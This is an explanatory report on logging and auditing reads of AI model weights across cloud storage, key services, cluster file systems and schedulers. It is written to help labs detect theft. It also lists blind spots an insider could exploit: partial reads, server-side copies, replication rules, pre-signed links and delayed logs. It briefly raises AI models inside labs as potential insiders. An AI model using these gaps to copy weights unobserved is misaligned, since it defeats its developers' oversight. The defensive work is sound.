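# Access logging and audit trails for reads of model weights

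## What counts as a read of model weights, and what is a record of it for?

An access log for model weights records each time a person or program copied an AI model, or part of one, out of the place where its developer stores it. Hospitals keep the same kind of log for patient records. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model. A study of how to protect weights from theft by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (short pieces of words) once the weights exist. A thief pays only the cost of running the model. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can also remove the safety training.

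A read is any operation that delivers stored weights, or part of them, to a person, a program or a machine. Reads include downloading a model to a laptop, copying it from one storage location to another, and loading it into the memory of a server that will answer customers' questions. Typing a question to that server is not a read, because the server returns only text. Listing the names of the files is not a read either, though a careful thief may start by doing so. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because the definition doesn't depend on motive, so a theft and the routine job that loads the model every morning are both reads.

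### How big a copy is

A hypothetical laboratory's main model has 500 billion parameters (learned numbers). In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights fill 1 TB. Engineers can also compress the weights to four bits each, with some loss of quality. The same model then takes up 250 GB, less than many laptops can store.

During training the laboratory regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands at that moment, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A checkpoint from which training can resume holds much more than the weights. Adam, the usual choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), keeps two running averages for every weight, and training in 16-bit format also needs a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights themselves. For the example laboratory the sum is:

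| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | For 500 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 1 TB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 2 TB |
| Adam's first average (momentum), 32-bit | 4 | 2 TB |
| Adam's second average (variance), 32-bit | 4 | 2 TB |
| Total | 14 | 7 TB |

*ZeRO* (2019), the paper behind this way of counting, gives 16 bytes per parameter because it counts memory during training, when gradients (the corrections worked out at each step) take two more bytes. A checkpoint can omit gradients because the next step produces new ones. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ratio as the table, with a full checkpoint taking at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model. The ratio also holds for BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists 329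 GB for the weights and 2.3 TB for each full checkpoint.

Other training recipes give different totals. MaxText's *Emergency checkpointing*, a guide for users of the MaxText training software, suggests a rule of thumb of 12 bytes per parameter, which would make 6 TB here. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that saves a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and a separate one of about 225 GB, with weights alone, for serving and evaluation. The smaller checkpoint is the greater concern, because a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer's state.

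### Where the copies sit and who reads them

Long-term copies are usually kept in object storage, a cloud service that stores files as "objects" in named buckets and delivers them over the network on request. A compute cluster often adds a shared file system, which every machine in the cluster can use as if it were a local disk. Other copies are on the disks of individual machines, in their ordinary memory, and in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that run the model. Some copies are in less secure places, and Thiergart noted in 2025 that researchers still sometimes had weights on their laptops. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways a thief can bypass an organisation's main defences.

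Training jobs read checkpoints heavily because machines fail. NVIDIA, in an article on the cost of checkpointing, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about eight a day. After each one, the job has to load its last good checkpoint. If the example laboratory had interruptions at the same rate, and every restart fetched the full 7 TB from a bucket once, a single training run would read about 56 TB a day. In practice, many restarts don't read from the bucket. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) describes a Google system that keeps checkpoints in a machine's own memory, in the memory of other machines and in cloud storage. A restarted job reads from the bucket only when no nearby machine has what it needs.

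Inference servers, the machines that run a finished or partly trained model to produce answers, read the weights when they start and again whenever the version changes. These routine reads can involve more than one company and continent. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, describes a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. At every training step, the training cluster uploads new weights to a shared bucket. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe, which Cursor runs with a partner company, Fireworks AI, each download the weights independently. Evaluation jobs separately fetch checkpoints across regions.

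Those uploads are also small, because Cursor sends only the differences from the previous version, which come to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Someone who already held one full copy could keep it up to date by reading a few gigabytes at a time, so the size of a read is a weaker guide to its value than it first appears.

Some developers transfer weights between machines without going through storage. These transfers are reads too, but the storage bucket's log will contain no entry for them. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, says that early reinforcement learning systems passed checkpoints through a network file system, with delays of tens of minutes, and that newer ones send weights directly from machine to machine. The system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends updated weights from the training GPUs to every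 inference GPU over a fast internal link.

People read weights far less often than machines do. Evaluators load checkpoints to measure what a model can do. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it computes, load them to inspect and alter the internals. RAND judged that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. Interpretability is probably the most awkward exception, because it is hard to build a narrow interface that lets a researcher examine any part of a model at will.

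### Permission, log, audit trail and review

Suppose an evaluator at the example laboratory loads a checkpoint. Security discussions often conflate four things related to this event.

The evaluator first received permission, which is a rule in the access system that lets the evaluator's account open those files. The rule exists whether or not the evaluator uses it, so a list of permissions shows only who could have read the checkpoint.

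The log is the storage system's record of serving the files. *Audit log*, a glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. A 7 TB checkpoint consists of many files, so one load produces many entries. Each entry may contain only the name of a service account, the identity that a program uses in place of a named person. The example account in MaxText's instructions for giving a training job access to a bucket is named "default", which doesn't identify a person.

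An audit trail connects entries in the storage log to the job that was running, the job to the evaluator who launched it, and the launch to a machine and a time. According to the *audit trail* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, the storage industry's association, the record must let somebody reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. The term is used loosely, however, and NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), an early bulletin on the subject, applies it to any series of records of computer events, including raw logs.

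During review, a person or program examines the trail and decides whether anything is wrong. Review is the easiest step to leave out because nothing breaks without it. The NIST bulletin notes that some organisations keep audit trails as insurance and open them only after a problem, and it warns that even the best trail is "of limited value without timely review".

### Four uses of a record

One reason to keep a record is deterrence. NIST argued in 1997 that people are less likely to get around the rules if they know that a log captures what they do. For that to work, they have to know about the log and believe that somebody looks at it. The second condition seems to matter more. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large medical centre whose monitoring system had flagged them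 for opening patient records without a work reason. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. Over the seven months of the trial, 4 of the warned employees did it again (2%), compared with 90 of the unwarned (40%). The system recorded both groups throughout, but only the warned group was told that someone had noticed.

That result only partly applies to weights. Nearly all the repeat offences involved the same patient as the first, which suggests curiosity about a particular person more than theft for gain. A hospital can also tolerate a first offence followed by a stern email, but a thief needs only one successful read to steal the weights.

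Detection means noticing a theft while there is still time to respond. It requires a log of reads, not just of logins or changed settings, along with a baseline of normal activity and a review quick enough to act on. A government agency detected an email intrusion this way in 2023. According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, it noticed that an application that did not normally open mailbox items was opening them. The intruders had forged login tokens with a Microsoft key, so the mail system treated them as legitimate users. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have exposed them. The agency was the State Department, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributed its success to paying for Microsoft's highest level of logging and analysing those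 logs with its own rules.

An investigation starts when somebody already suspects a theft, perhaps because of a tip or a resignation, and wants to know what happened. Speed matters less here, and the record's detail and how far back it goes matter more. NIST's minimum for an entry is the time, the user's identity, the program or command, and the result. For weights, an investigator would also want to know which files the read covered, how many bytes left storage, and which machine received them. The record has to begin before the suspicion arose, which may mean going back months. If the case goes to court, the laboratory has to be able to show that nobody has altered the record.

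The most demanding use of an access record is to show that nobody took the weights. After a scare, such as a compromised account, a laboratory would like to tell its board or a government that its model is safe. A log with no sign of theft supports that claim only to the extent that a theft would have left an entry. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of a theft at *p*, a theft would leave a recognisable trace with probability *d*, and innocent activity would leave no such trace. A clean record then lowers the chance of theft to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If the initial chance is 10%, a clean record lowers it to about 1% when the log would expose nine thefts in ten, but only to about 5% when it would expose half. Every copy outside the log's reach, whether on a laptop, in a forgotten storage bucket or in GPU memory, lowers *d*.

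### Why the insider is the hard case

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who already has legitimate access. An outsider's break-in often leaves something unusual in the record, such as an unfamiliar address, a string of failed logins, or an application that had never opened those files before. An insider reads the weights from the right account and machine, with permission, so the log entry for a theft can match the entry for a legitimate evaluation in everything but the timestamp. The theft differs only in the pattern of the reads or their purpose, and logs don't record purpose.

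The NIST bulletin described this problem in 1997. Access controls cannot stop people from using what they are entitled to use, so an organisation can only examine what they did. Its examples are an employee in a personnel office who prints far more records than the average user, and an engineer who makes heavy use of an outgoing modem in the week before quitting. Both stand out because their use is unusually heavy. At the example laboratory, the excess may be slight. One copy of the weights is less than 2% of the 56 TB that a single unlucky training run could read in a day, and a four-bit copy is less than 0.5%. Comparing people's reads with their own past reads works better than comparing them with the cluster's total, but an evaluator who loads a terabyte every working day already reads as much data as a theft would involve.

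The 32 experts RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies disagreed about much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that defending against them deserves significant effort. Measures against insiders also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, since the two look much alike in a log. Thiergart and the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* both extend the concern about insiders to AI models running inside the laboratory, which may have their own permissions.

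RAND's five security levels sort defences by the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers most of the professional attackers who act opportunistically, and SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL3 is the first level at which a system is supposed to withstand insiders. RAND does not require this at SL2, although it calls insiders one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3; a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. If those guesses are right, the leading laboratories have only recently reached the level that covers their own staff.

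RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many of those staff should be able to read the weights at all. Some insisted on cutting the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To resolve this, RAND suggests giving more people software that lets them work with a model without being able to copy it. That would also make the record easier to review, because people would rarely read the weights directly.

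## What does cloud storage record when someone downloads a checkpoint?

By default, the three largest cloud providers give customers no log of who downloaded a file. A laboratory has to turn on read logging in advance. If the evaluator at the example laboratory copies the main model's 1 TB of weights out of a bucket in S3, Amazon's storage service, the laboratory will have no log of who downloaded them unless read logging was already on.

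### From the request to the log entry

A download tool usually fetches a large file in parts, with many requests running at once. At 64 MB a part, the whole copy takes 15,625 requests. Each request is a `GetObject` call, S3's command for reading a file, signed with the evaluator's credentials. S3 checks the signature and the evaluator's permission to read the file, then sends the bytes.

Details of the call can also go to CloudTrail, the activity-recording service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. CloudTrail distinguishes management events, such as creating a bucket or changing who may open it, from data events, which are operations on the stored files. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail shows the last 90 days of changes to buckets by default but doesn't log requests for the files inside them. With the default settings, CloudTrail therefore wouldn't show the laboratory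 who copied the weights.

To record reads, an administrator sets up a trail, a standing instruction to deliver events to a log bucket, and includes data events in it. AWS notes that the "Event history" page in CloudTrail's console never shows data events, so a reviewer has to search the delivered log files. S3 Express One Zone, a faster type of storage that a laboratory might use for checkpoints, is a separate item in the trail's settings, so a trail that covers only ordinary buckets does not record reads from it.

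AWS says CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes of the call. Copying 1 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes a little over 13 minutes, so the first entries should arrive before a thief has finished. CloudTrail occasionally delivers an event twice with the same `eventID`, so anyone adding up bytes has to remove the duplicates first.

### What one entry contains

The most useful fields in one of the evaluator's 15,625 entries might look like this (the values are invented):

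| Field | Example value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2026-11-12, 09:14:07 UTC | When? |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | What operation? |
| `userIdentity` | role `evaluator`, session `jortiz` | Who? |
| `requestParameters` | bucket `lab-weights`, key `main/step-90000/part-0412` | Which checkpoint? |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 10.20.4.17 | From where? |
| `userAgent` | AWS command-line tool | With what software? |
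| `additionalEventData` | `bytesTransferredOut`: 64,000,000 | How many bytes? |

The time is the easiest field to trust because it comes from the clock of an AWS machine, which the evaluator can't change. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines it as the moment the request was completed.

The log entry gives the file's bucket and key (its full name), which identify the checkpoint only if the laboratory names its files well. A key such as `part-0412` doesn't show that the file belongs to the laboratory's best model, so somebody has to maintain a list that connects names to models.

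It can be hard to tell who downloaded a checkpoint. Staff at a large company typically sign in and then take on a role, a shared set of permissions, under a session name. In an old example on its security blog, AWS decoded an entry in which `bob@example.com` had used a developer role to read a file called "secretformula". That entry identifies a person because the login system put Bob's address in the session name. A program that takes on a role can use any session name its code supplies, and a thousand jobs may share the same name. CloudTrail's identity field also records the role behind the session and whether the user passed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), which helps an investigator trace the session to a login.

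The source address belongs to the machine that made the request or to a proxy in front of it. The `vpcEndpointId` field identifies the private connection, if any, that the request used to reach S3. If all legitimate reads go through the laboratory's own private connections, any successful read without one of their identifiers deserves immediate investigation.

AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, a guide to data events, says the byte count "might be available" for some operations, including `GetObject`, yet uses it in a sample query that ranks users by gigabytes downloaded. A laboratory should probably check a few of its own log entries before building an alarm on that field.

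### S3's other log

S3 also has its own server access log, with one line for each request to a bucket. S3 delivers the log to another bucket for free, so the laboratory pays only to store it.

The server access log is more detailed than CloudTrail in a few respects. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format*, it records the number of bytes sent and the full size of the file, which together show whether a request downloaded all of it. It also records how long the request took and its HTTP status, a standard code for how a web request ended. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* adds that the server access log includes requests that fail authentication, such as an attempt to read the weights bucket with an invalid key, while CloudTrail omits them.

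The log records less about who made the request. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1*, it omits whether the session used multi-factor authentication and the chain of roles behind the session. The sample download in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists the requester as `DataAnalystRole`, a role that anyone in a department could be using.

The usual complaint about server access logs is that they can be incomplete. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* describes delivery as best-effort and says that the log "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Most entries arrive within a few hours, but some come much later and a few never do. Yelp measured the delays across its own systems in 2025. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, fewer than 0.001% of the logs came more than two days late, and the slowest took about nine days.

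Random loss of log lines matters less for a full checkpoint than for a small file, because downloading a checkpoint produces many lines. If S3 lost one line in a thousand, which is far more than "rarely", the evaluator's copy would still leave about 15,600 lines. A fine-tuned adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour) might be downloaded in a single request, and at that rate one such download in a thousand would not be logged.

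The delay is a more serious weakness, because a thief can finish copying hours before the first line arrives. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026) announced that, as of June 2026, customers could send these lines to Amazon's monitoring service and set alarms on them. That makes them easier to search, but AWS still gives the delay as a few hours. CloudTrail can also have gaps. Its record format includes a code for events that a service could not log during an outage, though AWS calls these exceptionally rare. AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging operations on objects, and CloudTrail can add linked hashes that reveal later edits to its log files. It seems sensible to run both for a weights bucket, since the server access log costs little and provides a cross-check.

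### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's and Microsoft's clouds record mostly the same information under different names. The Azure names below are from Log Analytics, Microsoft's log search tool.

| | CloudTrail data event | S3 server access log | Google Data Access audit log | Azure resource log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | `userIdentity` | Requester | `principalEmail` | `RequesterObjectId` |
| Which file | bucket and key in `requestParameters` | Bucket, Key | `resourceName` | `Uri` |
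| When | `eventTime` | Time | `timestamp` | `TimeGenerated` |
| From where | `sourceIPAddress` | Remote IP | `callerIp` | `CallerIpAddress` |
| Bytes delivered | `bytesTransferredOut` | Bytes Sent | None listed in Google's storage guide | `ResponseBodySize` |
| To switch it on | Add data events to a trail | Enable it on the bucket | Enable `DATA_READ` | Create a diagnostic setting for `StorageRead` |

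Google always records changes to settings, and customers cannot turn this off. But Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that Data Access logs, which record reads, can be very large, so they are off by default except for its BigQuery database.

Google's log has some gaps that matter for weights. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* warns that if a signed-in user downloads a file with a browser outside Google's console, the entry omits the user's email address and IP address. The entry still gives the file and the time, so a laboratory could set an alert for any read of a weights bucket that has no email address. Google also doesn't log access to public files, whereas CloudTrail includes anonymous requests. If an administrator made the weights bucket public by mistake, Google's log would show the change but not the downloads that followed.

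A request to Google's cloud storage can also carry up to four labels that the laboratory chooses, such as a job number or a written justification, and Google copies them into the log entry. These labels make it much easier to connect a read to the job that caused it, but the requester writes them, so a thief can write false ones.

Azure Blob Storage produces logs automatically but stores none until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, which specifies which logs to keep and where to send them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. Reads, writes and deletions are separate log categories, so an administrator could keep the writes and leave out the reads.

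Whether Azure's logs identify the requester depends on how the requester signed in. If they used Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the log entry contains an identifier for the person or program. Azure also accepts a shared account key or a shared access signature (a link with permission built into it). Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* says that these two methods "provide no means of auditing individual identities", and recommends blocking both if the customer wants to audit individuals. Blocking them is probably the most valuable change a laboratory on Azure could make to its read logs, and it would not increase log volume.

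### Reads that a search for downloads misses

Several ways of taking model weights don't show up in a search for successful `GetObject` calls that returned a whole file, which is probably the search a reviewer would run to find out who downloaded a checkpoint.

Partial reads are the most common. When a tool requests part of a file, S3 returns HTTP status 206 ("partial content") instead of 200. An AWS sample query for finding the most-read files in a bucket counts only status 200, so it would miss all 15,625 requests if the evaluator's tool fetched every file in parts. In CloudTrail, a partial read is an ordinary `GetObject` entry with a smaller byte count, so the remedy is to add up the bytes for each person and checkpoint over a period. Even then, the total may not show whether someone read the whole file, because the server access log has no field for which part S3 sent. Ten reads of a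 tenth of a file could cover the whole file or the same tenth ten times.

A server-side copy duplicates a file from one bucket to another without passing it through the user's machine. CloudTrail records it as `CopyObject`, or as `UploadPartCopy` when the tool copies a large file in pieces. Several sample queries in AWS's guide to data events match only `GetObject`, `PutObject` and `DeleteObject`. One of these is the query for spotting access from other accounts, so an insider could copy the weights to an outside account without appearing in its results. The server access log records the read half of the copy under a separate name, `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET`.

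Google logs copies better, with one entry for the read and another for the write. If a tool copies with Google's rewrite operation, the read entry also includes the destination bucket. Azure logs a copy as `CopyBlob`, which Microsoft classes as a write in its sample queries, so a search for `GetBlob` won't find it.

Replication is a standing rule that makes S3 copy each new file in a bucket to a second bucket, which may belong to another account. An insider who can change bucket settings could set the rule once and have every later checkpoint copied automatically. CloudTrail records this change by default, as a management event called `PutBucketReplication`. That event names the person who set the rule. The copying is marked by a separate event, `InitiateReplication`, and S3 does it under a role. An alarm on `PutBucketReplication` for weights buckets is cheap to run and should almost never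 go off. When it does, the response is urgent because later downloads from the second bucket are logged in the account that owns that bucket and the account that reads from it.

A pre-signed link contains a signature that lets anyone with the link download one file without an account until the link expires. Creating the link produces no log entry because the signature is calculated on the creator's machine. Downloading the file produces a `GetObject` entry that combines the creator's identity with the address of whoever used the link, so a search for unfamiliar accounts won't find the download. Both S3 logs mark these requests with `QueryString` in the authentication method field, as a sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* shows. Ordinary signed requests have `AuthHeader` in that field.

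Azure's version of the link is the shared access signature. The log entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the signature but no name. To learn who received the link, the laboratory needs its own list of who was given each signature, and an insider who secretly makes a link won't add it to the list.

### The key service's record

Encryption can provide a second record of the same read. If the laboratory protects its weights with a master key from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), each file has its own data key, which S3 stores in encrypted form. To serve the file, S3 sends KMS a `Decrypt` request on the reader's behalf. KMS checks that the reader has permission to use the master key and decrypts the data key. CloudTrail records the request, including the reader's identity and, usually, the name of the file.

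S3 also has to decrypt a file to copy or replicate it, so these entries cover all the operations in the previous section. They count as management events, so a trail can capture them even if nobody switched on data events for the bucket.

The storage and key records both pass through CloudTrail, so a fault there could affect both. But the key can belong to a separate AWS account with different administrators. Each account then receives its own entry for the same request, linked by a shared identifier. If an insider who controls logging in the storage account stopped the entries there, the key's account would still have its own.

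The key record is less detailed than the storage log. It has no byte count, and the source address is usually "AWS Internal" because the request came from S3. What it captures also depends on encryption settings that a laboratory may have chosen for other reasons. By default, S3 encrypts every new file with keys it manages itself, and reads of those files leave no entry in KMS. Many customers who use KMS turn on bucket keys, which reduce the number of requests by temporarily reusing one key across many files. There are then far fewer entries, and they name only the bucket.

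AWS's guide to data events also suggests leaving KMS events out of a trail unless the customer needs them. That is reasonable for most companies, but a laboratory that did so would lose its second record of every read.

### What read logging costs

People commonly object that logging reads produces too many entries and costs too much, and vendors encourage this view. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* tells customers to be mindful of how long they leave data events on for a busy bucket. Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software, recommends turning data events on but warns of extra volume and cost.

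AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to a bucket. For the example laboratory, with reads in 64 MB parts, that comes to:

| Activity | Log entries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person copies the 1 TB of weights | 15,625 | 1.6 cents |
| A training run restarts eight times in a day, reading 7 TB each time | 875,000 | $0.88 |
| 1,000 servers each load the model once | 15.6 million | $15.63 |
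| The servers load it every day for 30 days | 469 million | $469 |

Daily loading and daily restarts together cost about $495 a month, or $6,000 a year. That is little to spend on protecting a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

Cost is a stronger objection if the laboratory logs every bucket. Training data often consists of huge numbers of small files, and every read of a file creates a log entry. If the laboratory's other buckets served 50 billion requests a month, logging them would cost $50,000 a month, and the weights would account for 1% of the bill. The cost is therefore a reason to log only some buckets, but excluding the weights would save very little.

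CloudTrail lets an administrator choose what to log by bucket, by how a file's name starts, or by type of operation. Google Cloud's setting is broader. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud settings, tests for read logging at the level of the project, Google's unit for grouping resources, so the simplest approach is to keep weights in their own project. On Azure, the equivalent is a separate storage account.

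If the trail covers only the known weights buckets, it will record a researcher copying a checkpoint into a scratch bucket, but not any later reads of that copy. It is safer to log every bucket except a short list of busy ones that hold no weights, because new or forgotten buckets are then logged by default. This costs somewhat more, but a mistake in the list is more likely to result in unnecessary logging charges than to hide a theft.

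Storing and searching the entries costs little. If each entry takes 1.5 KB, a month of the laboratory's weight reads produces about 740 GB of text. AWS says that such logs typically expand five to ten times when unzipped, so the compressed files would take up roughly 75 to 150 GB. Athena, Amazon's query tool, charges $5 per terabyte scanned, so searching the whole month would cost less than a dollar. Sending the same events straight to Amazon's monitoring service, where alarms can run on them, would cost about $500 a month.

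The key service's entries can be the expensive part, because they are management events. The first copy of management events is free, but each further copy costs $2.00 per 100,000 events, twenty times the rate for data events. Without bucket keys, every 64 MB read produces its own `Decrypt` entry. If a second trail in the same account also collected these entries, the servers' daily loading alone would add about $9,400 a month. The laboratory can avoid that charge by keeping them in exactly one trail per account.

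## What is recorded once the weights are on a compute cluster?

A storage bucket's log records reads of a checkpoint in the bucket, but not reads of copies stored elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator at the example laboratory starts a job that downloads the main model's 1 TB of weights and saves them on the cluster's shared file system as 200 files of 5 GB each. That download adds thousands of entries to the bucket's log. Dozens of colleagues and jobs may open the copy over the next month, but the log will not record those reads because they don't go through the bucket.

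Jobs make such copies for speed, and many also copy the files to the disks of individual machines. The laboratory needs records from the cluster itself to track the weights there. Several systems can supply these records, but each captures only part of a read, and most have to be turned on.

### What the shared file system records

Many large clusters use Lustre, an open-source file system. Lustre's metadata servers handle file names, permissions and requests to open files, while separate storage servers hold the contents. To read a checkpoint, a machine opens each file through a metadata server and then fetches the bytes directly from the storage servers.

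Lustre's metadata servers can keep an audit record called a changelog. Recording starts when an administrator registers a program to read the changelog, and by default it covers changes such as creating and deleting files. According to the Lustre manual, the administrator has to add opens and refused opens to the list of recorded events. Each open entry then gives the time, the user's ID number, the machine's network address, and whether the user opened the file for reading or writing. The entry doesn't include a byte count, because the file's data never passes through the metadata server. It identifies the file by an internal code, which can be converted to a name only while the file exists, so the collecting program should look up names as entries arrive.

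Lustre writes only one open entry per user and mode until that user closes the file, so that a job with thousands of processes doesn't fill the log. Little is lost when everyone has their own account, but a lot can be lost when an account is shared. If an inference service keeps a checkpoint open all day under one user ID, the rule in the manual implies that another open under the same ID adds no entry, even from a different machine. Giving each person and service a separate ID prevents most of these omissions.

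The manual also describes how to exempt groups of machines, such as backup machines, from the changelog, which makes sense for a busy archive of ordinary files. Auditing should stay on for any machine that can read weights, including backup machines, which may read every checkpoint the laboratory has.

The usual objection to logging file opens is that it slows the file system, because every open for reading causes a write on the metadata server. Andreas Dilger, a Lustre developer, initially expected auditing to add too much overhead, but thought one record per user per file would be reasonable. In *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, Buisson (2017) tested changelog auditing with 32 machines that together saturated a metadata server, and the changelog file became the bottleneck. He suggested keeping the changelog on a separate device or in memory.

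Loading a checkpoint is much less work for a metadata server, since it involves few opens and very large reads. If 1,000 servers each open and close the 200 files, they produce at most 400,000 entries, or 50 MB at Buisson's 125 bytes an entry. The logging problem comes from datasets of millions of small files on the same system. Lustre sets the list of logged events separately for each metadata server and can place a directory on a chosen one, so a laboratory could give its weights a dedicated metadata server and log every open there.

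A separate Lustre feature, jobstats, totals the bytes each job reads from each storage server. It is off by default, and it deletes a job's figures after the job has been idle for ten minutes, so another program has to collect them regularly. *who ate my iops* (2024), a set of slides about one site's monitoring, describes a collector that polls every Lustre server and combines the figures with details from the job scheduler. The site wanted to find out who was slowing down the file system, but the same data would also show which job read a terabyte.

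Other file systems make different compromises:

- IBM's Spectrum Scale logs opens for reading. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* says that it captures access by every route, including by root (the all-powerful administrator account) directly on a machine. The entries described in IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* include the file's size but not how much of it the user read.
- HPE's file system logs reads themselves, but merges repeats. In an example from HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, three reads of a file in six minutes can leave one entry.
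- Google's managed version of Lustre doesn't support the changelog command at all, according to Google Cloud's *Lustre commands*. A laboratory that keeps checkpoints there has to rely on records from the machines that read them.

### What the machine records

The shared file system's log doesn't cover a checkpoint on a machine's local disk, but the operating system can still record who opens it. Linux has a built-in audit system, and a program called auditd writes its entries to disk. An administrator can set a watch on a directory to log each time a program opens a file there for reading, or write broader rules that log system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system).

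Auditing has a reputation for being slow, which is accurate when the auditing is broad. Viswanath (2015), in *Linux audit performance impact*, reported that turning auditing on cut a machine's rate of open and close calls from 200,000 a second to 3,000. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich had auditd log 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write. This slowed a script that kept starting small programs about fivefold and a simulated mail server about eightfold. The mail server test also produced 26 GB of logs in three minutes.

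Neither result is good evidence of how much a watch on a weights directory would slow reads. Opening and closing the example model's 200 files takes 400 calls. At Viswanath's slow rate, those calls take 0.13 seconds, while reading 1 TB at 10 GB a second takes 100 seconds. Steve Grubb of Red Hat had found no noticeable slowdown from file watches in older tests, but in *Benchmarking the performance impact of auditd* (2013) he declined to guess how much broader rules would slow newer hardware.

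A laboratory that wants to record more than file opens will probably use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Microsoft has replaced auditd with eBPF in the Linux version of its Defender security software, partly to reduce the overhead of monitoring file reads and opens. But two popular eBPF tools, Tetragon and Tracee, lost about 90% of the events when Sekar and colleagues ran the mail server test. Their own eBPF tool, eAudit, lost none and used 4–5% extra processor time on the mail server and script tests. They tested it on up to 12 processor cores, whereas a GPU server may have more than a hundred, so a laboratory should first run its own test by opening a known number of files under full load and counting the log entries.

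Sekar and colleagues also acknowledge that the designers of Tetragon and Tracee may not have intended them to log everything. Logging only file opens in a few directories would create far fewer events, and I expect far fewer would be lost.

Counting the bytes in read calls can badly understate how much of a checkpoint a program loaded. Much machine-learning software uses memory mapping, in which the program opens a file and the kernel fetches its contents as needed, with no further read calls. Opening the file still leaves a log entry. For weights, logging every open is therefore better than logging every read call, and it adds less overhead.

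A file log records nothing more once the weights are in memory. The useful events to log then are one program attaching to another's memory and an administrator opening a shell on an inference server. Both should be rare enough in production for someone to review each one.

### Schedulers and containers

People usually run programs on a large cluster by submitting jobs to a scheduler, which decides where each job runs. They rarely start programs on the machines directly, so the scheduler's records show who was using a machine.

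Slurm, a common scheduler, keeps job records that its developer, SchedMD, documents in *sacct*. A record can include the user, the machines, the start and end times, and the command that submitted the job. It doesn't list the files the job opened or the address the user logged in from. Slurm can keep a copy of the job's script and settings, which might name the checkpoint, but only if an administrator turns that on.

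Some Slurm fields can mislead an investigator. Slurm reuses job numbers after they run out, so two jobs months apart can have the same number, and the investigator needs the submission time to distinguish them. Slurm can also report how many bytes a job read from disk, but it shows missing data as 0 for some measurements, so a zero is weak evidence that the job read nothing.

Many laboratories also use Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers (isolated packages that hold a program and what it needs to run). Its audit log covers requests to the central service that controls the cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an entry at the basic logging level includes the user, the time, the action and the affected resource. Kubernetes logs no audit events without a policy file.

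The Kubernetes API server's audit log can show that somebody started a container with access to the weights directory, or opened a shell inside one that was already running. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* specifies a unique ID for every request, which helps an investigator group the entries for each request. The log doesn't record what the program or person did inside the container, so reads there show up only in the records of the file system or the machine.

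### Logins and network traffic

Before submitting a job, a person usually connects to a login machine, which logs the account, the time, the source address and the key or certificate used. Some organisations also route these connections through a gateway that records the whole session, so a reviewer can replay what appeared on the screen.

Session recordings show clearly what an administrator did by hand. They show much less when the administrator runs a script, because they capture only the one command, and the script may open a thousand files. File transfers and browser notebooks often bypass the terminal, so they need their own logs. Session recordings can also contain passwords and private messages, which is a good reason to limit who can watch them.

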